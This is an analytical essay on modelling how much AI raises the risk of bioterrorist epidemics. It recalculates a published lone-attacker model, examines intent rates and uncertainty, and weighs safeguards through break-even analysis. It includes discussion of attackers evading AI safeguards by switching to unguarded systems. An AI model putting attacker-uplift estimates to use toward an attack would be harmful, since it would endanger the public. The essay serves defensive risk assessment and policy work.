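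The records would be more useful if companies tracked users over time. Righetti counts someone as an attacker after a month of serious effort, and a company could measure how many flagged users return to the subject for that long. It could also check whether users who get no help with one weapon start asking about another, which would be direct evidence of switching. To turn these measurements into an intent rate, investigators would have to find out what a random sample of these users did offline. The Florida case shows that this is possible for one person, but doing it for a sample would raise serious privacy questions.

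### Linking intent to the chance of success

Dugan and colleagues set out a simple rule for when a crime is worth attempting. With p as the chance of success, a person is more likely to try if

p × benefit of success > (1 − p) × cost of failure

Rearranging the condition gives p > cost ÷ (benefit + cost). Someone who sees the benefit as nine times the cost needs a 10% chance of success. If AI raises the chance from 1% to 11%, the only new attackers are people whose thresholds lie between those figures. A person who doesn't fear prison or death has a threshold near zero and would already be trying. The number who try could therefore be nearly fixed among suicidal attackers but quite responsive to the chance of success among people with more to lose.

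The rule leaves out the months of preparation and the other weapons a person could choose. To someone considering a biological attack, both could matter more than the risk of punishment.

Since nobody knows the thresholds, a modeller can use one number, e, for how strongly intent responds:

new intent rate = old intent rate × (new chance of success ÷ old chance)^e

If e is 0, the number who try stays fixed. If e is 1, doubling the chance of success doubles the number who try, so successful attacks rise fourfold. The table shows values of e that fit several sets of figures, and how the number who try would change under each if the chance of success rose elevenfold, as it does for science graduates in Righetti's AI scenario.

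| Basis | e | Change in intent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intent | 0 | none |
| Righetti's AI scenario, science graduates | 0.29 | 2 times |
| Righetti's baseline, PhDs compared with science graduates | 0.62 | 4.4 times |
| US hijackings after screening | 0.89 | 8.5 times |

Righetti's assumptions imply that intent is more strongly linked to the chance of success when comparing groups than when following one group over time. The two links needn't be equally strong, because he also attributes PhDs' higher rate of intent to their greater awareness of the option. Still, a modeller who believes PhDs are more willing mainly because they are more likely to succeed should expect graduates' intent to more than double when AI makes them eleven times as likely to succeed.

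The hijacking value is probably too high for this purpose. Screening raised the chance of arrest as well as lowering the chance of success, and several security measures began at about the same time. The calculation also works only for some flights. For non-terrorist hijackings worldwide, attempts fell by 63% while the estimated chance of success hardly changed, perhaps because the least capable hijackers stopped trying. The link between the chance of success and the number of attempts may also change over time. Clauset (2010) found that Palestinian groups' choices responded to public support and expected countermeasures, but that these relationships often changed considerably over time.

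No single value of e can hold indefinitely, because AI can't draw in more people than would want the result. The ceiling is the number who would cause an epidemic if it took no effort. A better curve would level off as it approached that number, but there is no reliable estimate of it.

Whether people try depends on the chance of success they perceive, which may differ from the actual chance. Experts and forecasters expected novices with language models to do about five times as well in the laboratory as they actually did. If would-be attackers overestimate AI's help in the same way, AI could increase the number of attempts before it makes them much more likely to succeed. Those attempts would mostly fail, and some would give police a chance to intervene. A model should therefore use the perceived chance to calculate how many people try and the actual chance to calculate how many succeed.

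Counting attempts would be a slow way to estimate e. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide. If databases recorded every attempt, about three and a half years of data would give a four in five chance of detecting a doubling at the 5% significance level. If they recorded one in ten, it would take 35 years. A temporary rise in attempts could also be mistaken for a lasting one. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British targets jumped and then fell, leaving the average unchanged, because terrorists had brought planned attacks forward.

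Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying more common crimes, particularly where a tool suddenly became available, as when exploits were leaked in 2017. They could also ask convicted attackers which weapons they considered, what chance of success they expected and why they rejected the alternatives. Expert panels could estimate each group's intent rate at two chances of success, such as 1% and 10%, instead of giving a single figure. These estimates would still be judgements, but they would at least show what value of e the experts had in mind.

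## How far do the conclusions move when the assumptions change?

Righetti estimates that a sufficiently capable AI system could raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. He publishes enough of his inputs that readers can change them and recalculate. The number of people who want to cause an epidemic strongly affects the size of the risk, but it has much less effect on the factor by which AI multiplies that risk.

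### The AI scenario

The scenario assumes that an AI system passes two tests and that nobody adds further safeguards. One is the laboratory trial described earlier, in which success among science graduates rises by ten percentage points. In the other, graduates use the system to write attack plans, and national security judges give the plans an average score of 7 out of 9. Righetti's results, with 90% credible intervals, are:

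| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

To get these results, he raises laboratory success from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs, from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the intent rate for the last two groups.

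Multiplying these inputs gives an annual risk of 1.4% with the 33% operational success rate for non-PhDs in his summary table, or 1.1% with the 26% in his detailed results. The lower rate gives a result closer to his published 1.05%, so the recalculations below use it and start from a baseline of 0.16%. All results below are recalculated from his inputs unless they are attributed to Righetti or another source.

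He leaves operational success unchanged, even though one of the two tests is about planning. He reasons that AI would help people plan but also bring less able people to that stage, and that these effects roughly cancel. If AI instead made everyone as successful at that stage as PhDs are, the risk would be 2.5% a year.

The death tolls in the table are medians. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the mean with AI is about 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, compared with 8,000 or 9,000 at baseline. AI therefore raises the mean by at least 50,000 deaths a year, but the median by only 12,000. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, so his increase of 12,000 comes to about $100 billion a year, and an increase of 50,000 would come to about $440 billion.

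In a more severe scenario, AI also helps to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. Righetti raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Without any change to his assumptions about attackers, he gets an annual risk of 1.3% and 52,000 expected deaths. Multiplying his best guesses would give 1.7% and 170,000. His results are lower because his simulated medians follow the geometric midpoints of his ranges, which are below his best guesses (24% rather than 30% for the chance of an epidemic, and 3.2 million rather than 10 million for deaths).

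The six subject experts who reviewed his model expected a smaller change in the main scenario. Their median estimates rose from 75,000 to 350,000 for the number of capable people and from 0.2% to 0.6% for the annual risk.

### Absolute and relative risk

The annual number of epidemics in the model is a sum over the three education groups:

expected epidemics = chance a release becomes an epidemic × sum of (capable people × intent rate)

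If every group's intent rate is ten times as high, the sum is ten times as high both with and without AI, so the ratio between the two results stays the same. The table shows this for Righetti's AI scenario without his assumption that AI raises intent.

| Intent compared with Righetti's rates | Baseline risk | Risk with AI | Ratio | Extra epidemics per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-thirtieth | 0.005% | 0.023% | 4.2 | 0.2 |
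| One-tenth | 0.016% | 0.069% | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| The same | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Ten times | 1.6% | 6.9% | 4.2 | 53 |

The top row scales every group by the ratio between his main rate for science graduates and the one-in-a-billion rate in his appendix. Even if AI were certain to quadruple the risk, that could mean one extra epidemic every 19 years or one every 5,700 years.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes the relative approach for biological risk. It models only the chance that an attack succeeds and gives no values for the number of attacks a year or the harm per success. If AI doubles the chance of completing one stage of an attack, the risk doubles whatever those values are, provided that AI has no effect on how many people attack. But nobody can calculate the number of deaths without the missing values.

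Righetti estimates that AI increases the risk of an epidemic by about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10, so even the low end is an increase. He gets this range by subtracting the baseline from the AI scenario. Comparing the two scenarios' separate intervals can be misleading, because most of the uncertainty is common to both. If few people want to cause an epidemic, the risk is low with or without AI. So although the top of the baseline interval, 1.4%, is higher than his central estimate with AI, this doesn't mean that AI could make no difference.

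The ratio also depends on what the baseline includes. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. In the trial that defines Righetti's scenario, the control group can use AI systems from 2023. Suppose those older systems had already raised graduates' laboratory success from 0.5% to 1%, and newer AI then raised it to 11%. The ratio would be 11 with Righetti's baseline and 22 with Murray and colleagues' baseline.

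### How much of the increase comes from higher intent?

The ratio of 4.2 is well below the sevenfold increase that Righetti reports. The difference is his assumption that AI doubles intent among people without a biology doctorate. Applying his changes one at a time shows the size of each:

| Change | Annual risk after the change |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.28% |
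| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.69% |
| Science graduates' intent doubles | 1.03% |
| Others' intent doubles | 1.14% |

With intent held fixed, the risk rises to 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so this one change cuts the increase by 46%. With the higher operational success rate from his summary table, the cut is almost the same, at 47%.

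Most of the effect of doubling intent depends on more non-specialists being able to succeed, since each newly capable person is also twice as likely to try. If intent doubled first, while few non-specialists could succeed, the risk would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. If it doubled second, it would account for nearly half the total increase. Averaging the two orders attributes about a quarter of the increase to intent.

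Modellers also have to avoid counting the same people twice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) asks whether AI help with planning would enable more people to attempt attacks or make their attempts more likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, the higher laboratory success rate already accounts for people who become able to attack, so the increase in intent should cover only people who become more willing to try.

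The reviewers disagreed about whether to raise the estimate of intent. One considered doing so but decided it was too speculative, and two others made similar points. Another expected attempts to become more likely in every group, with the largest rise among science graduates.

The factor of two is itself a guess. If intent responds to the chance of success with a strength e, as in the formula given earlier, the risk with AI could be considerably higher than Righetti estimates:

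| Value of e | Where it comes from | Annual risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed intent | 0.7% |
| 0.29 | Righetti's doubling for science graduates | 1.2% |
| 0.62 | His baseline gap between PhDs and science graduates | 2.3% |
| 0.89 | US hijackings after airport screening | 4.1% |

This calculation applies the response to every group, including PhDs, so the second row is slightly above his result. The hijacking value is probably too high here, but the third row uses only his own assumptions about how willing different groups are, and it is still double his estimate.

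### Where the uncertainty comes from

Righetti attributes his wide intervals mainly to uncertainty about the intent of biology PhDs and the chance of an exceptionally deadly epidemic. His published ranges are enough to check the claim about PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk.

If each factor is lognormal and the errors in the factors are independent, the variances of the factors' logarithms add up, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each factor's variance is proportional to the square of log(top of the interval ÷ bottom of the interval). A factor's share of the uncertainty is therefore its squared log ratio divided by the sum of the squared log ratios for all the factors.

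| Factor for biology PhDs | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Log (base 10), squared | Share, epidemic risk | Share, expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40,000–400,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 15.3% | 9.5% |
| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 10 | 1.00 | 15.3% | 9.5% |
| Operational success | 40–100% | 2.5 | 0.16 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Intent per million a year | 0.03–3 | 100 | 4.00 | 61.3% | 38.0% |
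| Release becomes an epidemic | 10–40% | 4 | 0.36 | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100 | 4.00 | – | 38.0% |

The squares add up to 6.52 without deaths per epidemic and 10.52 with them. Intent therefore accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty about whether PhDs will cause an epidemic, and 38% of the uncertainty about how many people they will kill. Deaths per epidemic account for another 38% of the uncertainty about how many people they will kill, which agrees with his explanation.

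The assumptions behind this split are rough. For example, they treat operational success as lognormal, even though it can't exceed 100%. But they still reproduce his simulation well. Without the last two rows, the top of the interval for attacks by PhDs is 303 times the bottom. His simulated interval runs from 0.02% to 6% a year, a factor of 300.

The 90% interval for the chance that PhDs cause an epidemic spans a factor of about 360. Knowing the exact laboratory success rate would narrow that to 220, and knowing the exact intent rate would narrow it to 39. The interval for expected deaths spans a factor of 1,750. Knowing the exact intent rate would still leave it at 360, because the epidemic's deadliness would remain just as uncertain.

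Intent matters somewhat less for science graduates, accounting for half the uncertainty about whether they will cause an epidemic. Laboratory success accounts for about a third, because Righetti is less sure how well graduates would do in the lab. In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor played the key role in AI's effect, although they divided up the increase in risk rather than the uncertainty about it.

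All these shares depend on how uncertain Righetti says he is. If the top of his interval for PhDs' intent were extended to 30 per million, so that it included the survey median, intent's share of the uncertainty about epidemics would rise from 61% to 78%.

His interval for the three groups combined is probably too narrow. He gives 0.02% to 6% a year for attacks by PhDs, about 0% to 2% for science graduates and about 0% to 1% for everyone else. If he had misjudged intent in the same direction for all three, the low ends would add up to about 0.02% and the high ends to 9%. His combined interval is 0.1% to 8%, which suggests that the simulation drew each group's errors separately, so a low value for one group was often offset by a higher value for another. But if wanting to cause an epidemic is rarer than he thinks, it is probably rarer among both PhDs and graduates. Accounting for this would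 mostly lower the bottom of the interval, so the baseline risk could be several times smaller than the bottom of his published range.

The range for people without a science degree also seems to contain an error. Righetti's best guess for their intent is 0.01 per million, but his interval of 0.003 to 0.3 is the same as the one for science graduates and has a geometric midpoint of 0.03. Using 0.03 would hardly change the baseline risk. With AI, where he doubles intent, it would raise the annual risk from 1.1% to about 1.6%.

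### Specialists and everyone else

The ratio stays at 4.2 if all the intent rates are multiplied by the same factor, but it changes if one group's rate rises or falls relative to the others. The next table varies only the intent rate of PhDs. The other groups keep Righetti's baseline rates, and AI is assumed to improve laboratory success without raising intent.

| PhDs' intent compared with science graduates' | Baseline risk | Risk with AI | Ratio | PhDs' share of attacks, baseline | PhDs' share, with AI |
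|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.05% | 0.46% | 10 | 9% | 2% |
| Equal | 0.05% | 0.47% | 8.8 | 22% | 5% |
| 10 times (Righetti) | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4.2 | 74% | 35% |
| 100 times (as in the survey medians) | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.3 | 97% | 84% |

The ratio is an average of AI's effect on each group, weighted by the group's share of the baseline risk. AI doubles the success of PhDs, multiplies that of science graduates by 11 and multiplies that of everyone else by 10. With Righetti's intent rates, this gives

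0.74 × 2 + 0.19 × 11 + 0.06 × 10 ≈ 4.2

If PhDs are more willing to attack, the risk is higher but AI increases it by a smaller proportion, because most of the likely attackers are already fairly capable. People who disagree about how willing PhDs are can therefore differ by a factor of more than 20 on the baseline risk but by a factor of only six on the risk with AI.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most, and describes the average US mass shooter as someone without particular expertise or resources. If people who want to cause an epidemic are similar, the top two rows are more realistic than Righetti's. Four of the six reviewers who commented on technical education and radicalisation also thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, but the survey medians suggest the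 opposite.

The disagreement matters most for an AI system that helps novices but not PhDs. If intent were equal across groups, such a system would still multiply the risk by 8.6. The multiplier would be 3.5 with Righetti's rates, and only 1.3 if PhDs were 100 times as willing to attack as science graduates. In that last case, developers would learn little about the total risk from a trial with novices, however large the effect.

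Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) reaches a similar result with a more abstract model, in which an attacker must complete a series of independent steps and powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones. The most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor when there are many steps, but weak actors can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. In an invented example, one expert has a 90% chance of completing each step, and 1,000 novices have a 20% chance each. If everyone tries once and there are five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.59 for the expert and 0.32 for the novices combined. With three steps and the same chances at each step, the expert's figure rises to 0.73 and the novices' to 8.

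### Changing one factor or two

Righetti tested his model by sorting 100 million simulations by the value of a single input. When he varied the laboratory success rate of science graduates, median expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year even at 10%. When he varied their rate of intent instead, deaths stayed below 33,000 even at one per million. With both inputs at those values, deaths exceeded 100,000.

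Intent appears to matter more than ability in these tests because he raised it 33-fold, from 0.03 to 1 per million, while raising laboratory success tenfold, from 1% to 10%. In a model that multiplies its factors, a tenfold rise in either has the same effect on the expected number of attacks. One per million is also above the top of his own 90% interval for science graduates, which is 0.3 per million.

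Changing either input alone has a limited effect because science graduates account for only about 19% of the baseline risk. Making them ten times as dangerous raises the total 2.7-fold. When both inputs rise, the graduates' contribution grows 333-fold and the other groups add little to the total.

The limit of 33,000 therefore applies to a change in only one group. If Righetti had underestimated intent by the same factor of 33 in all three groups, the baseline risk without AI would be about 5% a year. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 135,000 expected deaths a year. An error in the same direction for every group is quite plausible, because all his intent rates come from much the same evidence.

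### Attackers outside the model

An article in Time argues that efforts to prevent AI misuse focus too much on the lone attacker with a virus and much less on other threats. Varying Righetti's inputs can't show how much this focus matters, because his table has no row for organised groups or governments.

As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 organisations with moderate resources and one in 1,000 of them tries to cause an epidemic in a given year. If each attempt has a 45% chance of releasing a working virus and a release has the usual 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, these groups add about a 0.9% chance of an epidemic each year, more than five times the baseline for lone attackers. The 45% is the middle of the range that Rose and colleagues gave for somewhat capable groups.

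Suppose also that AI helps lone attackers as it does in the fixed-intent scenario but doesn't help organisations. The total risk would then rise from 1.1% to 1.6%, a factor of 1.5 instead of 4.2. If only one organisation in 100,000 tried each year, the factor would be about 4. AI multiplies the risk from lone attackers by the same factor however common intent is overall, but the factor for the total risk changes because it depends on how much of that risk comes from attackers who could already succeed without AI.

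## Can decisions rest on assumptions this uncertain?

An AI company must decide whether to release a system even when its estimate of the number of attackers could be wrong by a factor of 30. The US government faced a similar problem in 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk calculation. Risk analysts argued for years about whether anyone should use it. Some of their objections also apply to AI misuse models, while others are specific to the DHS model's design and purpose.

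### The dispute over the government's model

The DHS assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, to help the government decide where to spend money on defence. It used an event tree, a branching diagram of the ways an attack could unfold. The tree started with how often terrorists would initiate an attack. Dozens of specialists estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices, such as the agent and the target, and the model multiplied the probabilities along each branch.

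DHS had asked a committee of the National Research Council to review the method. In 2008 the committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. It mainly objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes, whereas terrorists look at a country's defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. The committee wanted analysts to calculate the probability of each choice from a model of the terrorists' reasoning, rather than ask experts for it. It also called the stage on attack frequency "a distracting embellishment" and wanted DHS to remove it.

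Removing that stage makes sense for a ranking. If attacks are equally frequent whatever the agent, multiplying every agent's risk by that frequency doesn't change the order. But the total amount worth spending on defence and the risk from releasing an AI system both depend on how often anyone attacks. The committee also complained that DHS had published only relative risks, because officials need some sense of the actual probabilities. Without a frequency, a model can be used to estimate only the risk per attack.

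In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) also warned that multiplying many small probabilities makes a terrible scenario look negligible. They thought the method would have rated the attacks of 11 September 2001 an insignificant risk, because experts would have given low probabilities to both the target and the weapon.

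This argument is weaker, because multiplying small probabilities isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major attack in a given year, and terrorists are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 combinations of target and weapon. Each combination has a probability of only 0.005%, but together they add up to 5%. The mistake would be to judge each one separately, as an AI company would if it split misuse into dozens of narrow scenarios and compared each with a risk threshold. Righetti's model avoids this by not specifying the virus or the target.

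Responding to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said the specialists had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had defended this possibility in a meeting. It also objected that the committee's alternative assumed terrorists would know which choices cause the most harm, when the government itself could not always predict this, even after a decade of work on its own models. A realistic version, it said, would need data on what terrorists believe about the consequences, and such data did not exist.

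The committee was right that attackers adapt, and adaptation can make AI safeguards much less effective. If a safeguard stops 90% of the attackers who use one company's system, but two-thirds of those it stops switch to a similar system without safeguards, it prevents only 30% of the attacks. But DHS's objection is also strong for the attackers in Righetti's model, who are mostly amateurs working alone and unlikely to know the best plan. And a model of how terrorists choose between attacks can't replace the intent rate, because it doesn't estimate how many people want to attack.

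### When attackers know more than the analyst

In a 2010 article, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the usual formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so terrorism isn't fundamentally different from engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know, which may be quite different from what the analyst knows.

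In one of their examples, experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads it avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work. The attacker picks the third, so publishing the ranking has made it wrong. An estimate of how many people will try is less vulnerable to this problem, since no attacker gains anything by proving it wrong. Publishing it could still affect the number of attempts if it persuaded people that AI had made success more likely.

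Brown and Cox's main example has two attack plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from their figures.

| | Attacker can't test plan B first | Attacker can test plan B first |
|---|---|---|
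| Defend heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Defend partly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker will choose B, as a simple model predicts, the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they switch to A 40% of the time, and defending against both saves more lives. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here is defending against both.

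But if the attacker can't test plan B, defending against both plans doubles the expected deaths. A defender who wants to minimise expected deaths should defend against both only if there is more than a 62.5% chance that the attacker can test plan B. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn. So their example is a good reason to account for the attacker's information, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless.

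They also conclude that the risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because the attacker gives up if neither will work. Testing does make an attempt less likely, but it makes a successful attack more likely. Compared with testing neither plan, testing both lowers the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%, but every attempt then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An AI system that helped people recognise hopeless plans could likewise reduce attempts while increasing successes.

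A second example shows how past success rates can mislead. In these invented records, the defender can see only the bottom row:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks more dangerous only because skilled attackers usually chose it. Type B is easier for both groups. If better defences against type A pushed everyone towards type B, each group's success rate would roughly double. Records of failed biological plots could mislead in the same way. If most of the plotters had little training, their failures are weak evidence of what biologists could do. Righetti partly deals with this problem by making a separate estimate for each education group.

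Attackers can also wait. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches a chosen level. If some people who want to cause an epidemic are waiting for better AI, the past rate of attempts understates how many will try later.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of facts they don't have. They also warned against being impressed by high accuracy scores. The developers of a US military system for forecasting conflicts found that simple models relying largely on past conflicts could come close to its target of 80% accuracy. But a model that only projects the past forward misses the start and end of every conflict. Similarly, anyone who predicts each year that no lone attacker will cause an epidemic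 has been right so far, but that record doesn't help estimate the risk.

### Models that nobody can test

*Rare Events* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have never happened. It added that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

The first claim clearly applies to Righetti's estimate for epidemics. It applies less to cyber models, which modellers can check against annual losses. But the Defense Department asked JASON whether models could accurately anticipate particular threats, including the people and places involved. Estimating an annual rate is less ambitious, and a rough rate can be enough for some decisions.

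JASON recommended working on smaller pieces of the problem that researchers can test. Misuse risk models already divide the problem into pieces, and the laboratory trial with novices tested one of those pieces. Intent is much harder to test. JASON suggested paying more attention to motive, which may be easier to measure. A grandson in debt has a motive to kill his rich grandmother, but no intent until he decides to do it. For epidemic terrorism, though, most of the uncertainty is in the step from motive to intent.

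JASON also warned against building models too early and neglecting data collection, and against relaxing scientific standards because the threat seems urgent. It admitted that the long-term research it preferred might not meet immediate needs. A company with a finished AI system can't wait decades for that research, and it takes some risk whether or not it has a model to estimate it.

In *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*, Aven and Renn (2009) keep quantitative assessment but want analysts' descriptions of uncertainty to go beyond probabilities and expected values and include written judgements and scenarios. In Righetti's summary table, for example, a note beside each number could show that the population figures come largely from education statistics and the intent rates largely from judgement, although these notes wouldn't determine whether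 a company should release its system.

### Is a calculation better than a single guess?

Instead of estimating each factor, a modeller could ask experts for the total risk. The product of six guesses may be no better than a direct guess at the total. Experts may agree more on narrow questions, but that agreement can be misleading if they would disagree about how to combine the answers. A formula that multiplies fixed factors can also leave out important effects that an expert estimating the total can allow for. In cybercrime, for example, a very profitable attack attracts more criminals, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences.

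On the other hand, experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and are more likely to have the same scenario in mind when they answer them. An estimate of the total also doesn't show which safeguard would reduce it most. Modellers can get some of the benefits of both methods by asking for both the factors and the total. Doing so revealed the conflict between the 2025 panel's overall forecast and its answers on intent.

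A stronger objection to using these probabilities in public policy is that a government that restricts a technology should have reasons that people who disagree can check. A probability can come from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. For epidemic terrorism, the record consists of a few disputed cases, there is no tested theory of who will attempt it, and nobody can check the judgements against outcomes. Estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, officials could pick whichever number supported the policy they already wanted.

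A government that rejects a safeguard because the intent rate is unknown is acting as if the rate were too low to matter. Published numbers at least give critics something to check, such as the thirtyfold gap between Righetti's appendix and his main table. Nuclear safety gives some reason to think uncertain risk models can be useful. The first systematic study of US reactor risks, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with minor events the same year. Unlike attackers, reactors don't adapt to safety measures, so this example offers only limited support for models of attackers.

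These replies justify using a model to organise and check an argument, but not a law that depends on whether the risk is 0.9% or 1.1%. A policy is better founded if it makes sense across most of the plausible range.

### How likely must an attack be?

Break-even analysis is one way to look for such policies. An analyst works out how much a safeguard must reduce the probability of an attack to be worth its cost, then judges whether the safeguard is likely to reduce it that much.

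Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), in *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, used a related method that treats preparedness as a kind of insurance:

fair yearly cost = reduction in annual probability × avoidable loss

They assumed that an attack would happen once in 100 years without extra precautions, and calculated the value of reducing this to once in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. The reduction in annual probability is 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 percentage points, so the fair cost hardly changes. Nearly all of it depends on the starting figure of 1% a year, which they chose purely as an illustration. Rearranging the formula removes the need to choose a starting figure:

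required reduction in annual probability = yearly cost ÷ avoidable loss

An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate, would cause a loss of about $22 trillion at his value of $8.75 million per death. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth its cost if it lowers the annual probability of such an epidemic by more than about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 22,000.

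In Righetti's main AI scenario, the annual risk rises by 0.9 percentage points. A safeguard that prevented half of this increase would reduce the risk by 0.45 points, almost 100 times the reduction needed to justify its cost. It would therefore be worthwhile even if people were almost 100 times less willing to attack than he assumes. His appendix gives an intent rate for science graduates that is 30 times lower. If the rate were 30 times lower for every group, the benefit would still be about three times the cost.

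The margin is much smaller with other assumptions. The rows below all use Righetti's 0.9-point increase, but the costs and the effectiveness of the safeguards are invented.

| Example | Yearly cost | Deaths per epidemic | Share of added risk prevented | Yearly benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | 2.5 million | 50% | $98 billion | 98 |
| Smaller epidemic | $1 billion | 100,000 | 50% | $3.9 billion | 3.9 |
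| Higher cost | $50 billion | 2.5 million | 50% | $98 billion | 2.0 |
| Weak safeguard | $1 billion | 2.5 million | 1% | $2.0 billion | 2.0 |
| Smaller epidemic, fairly weak safeguard | $1 billion | 100,000 | 10% | $0.8 billion | 0.8 |

The last column also shows the factor by which intent could fall before the safeguard stopped being worthwhile. The safeguard would still be worthwhile after a thirtyfold reduction only in the starting case. In the final row, it isn't worthwhile even at Righetti's rates.

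Any estimate of the share of risk a safeguard prevents must allow for attackers who switch to another system. If several companies offer similar systems and only one adds a safeguard, most attackers will go elsewhere, so the safeguard may fail the test even though it could easily pass if every company adopted it. A regulator should therefore apply the test to the whole industry, because a company that considers only its own safeguard might wrongly conclude that nobody should act.

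A safeguard that blocks attackers may also refuse legitimate biologists. If a $1 billion safeguard delayed medical research enough to cause 114 extra deaths a year, those deaths would add about $1 billion at Righetti's value per death, bringing the safeguard's total cost to about $2 billion.

Each new safeguard can prevent only the risk that the others have left. Suppose each costs $1 billion a year and halves the remaining added risk. The first is worth $98 billion, the second $49 billion, and so on. At Righetti's rates, only the first seven are worth their cost. If intent is 30 times lower, only the first two are. The intent rate may therefore make little difference to whether a company should have any safeguards, but a large one to how many.

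When the required reduction is as small as one in 22,000, the argument also risks justifying almost any precaution against an imaginable catastrophe. A small side effect could also cancel the benefit, for instance if a safeguard drove attackers to systems that nobody monitors. The argument therefore needs some evidence that the real reduction is well above the required one. The low end of Righetti's range for the added risk is 0.1 percentage points, and half of that is still 11 times the required reduction. This is reassuring if his low end is low enough, but he probably made his intervals too narrow.

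### Thresholds for severe harm

Comparing an estimate with a fixed threshold is less reliable than break-even analysis when the two numbers are close. Righetti concludes that an AI system like the one in his main scenario would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. He gives the threshold as $100 billion, and his estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year comes to $105 billion, only 5% more.

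The experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave a median increase of 6,000 deaths a year, or about $53 billion, which is below the threshold. Using the means of his own distributions instead of the medians gives more than $400 billion. A company could therefore place the same system above or below the threshold, depending on whose estimates it used and whether it took the mean or the median. The break-even result is much more stable. Even with the reviewers' lower figure, a safeguard that prevented half the extra deaths would bring about $26 billion a year in benefits at a cost of $1 billion.

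It also matters whether the threshold applies to average damage per year or to a single event. Righetti compares it with an annual average, so the number of attackers affects whether it is reached. If the threshold applies to a single event, an outbreak that kills about 11,400 people would reach it, however unlikely that outbreak is.

Companies can avoid relying on assumptions about attackers by setting thresholds for capabilities instead of harm. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers can apply this threshold without estimating how many novices want to create such threats. For the same reason, a company can't use it to work out how much to spend on safeguards once a model crosses it.

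### Assuming that an attacker exists

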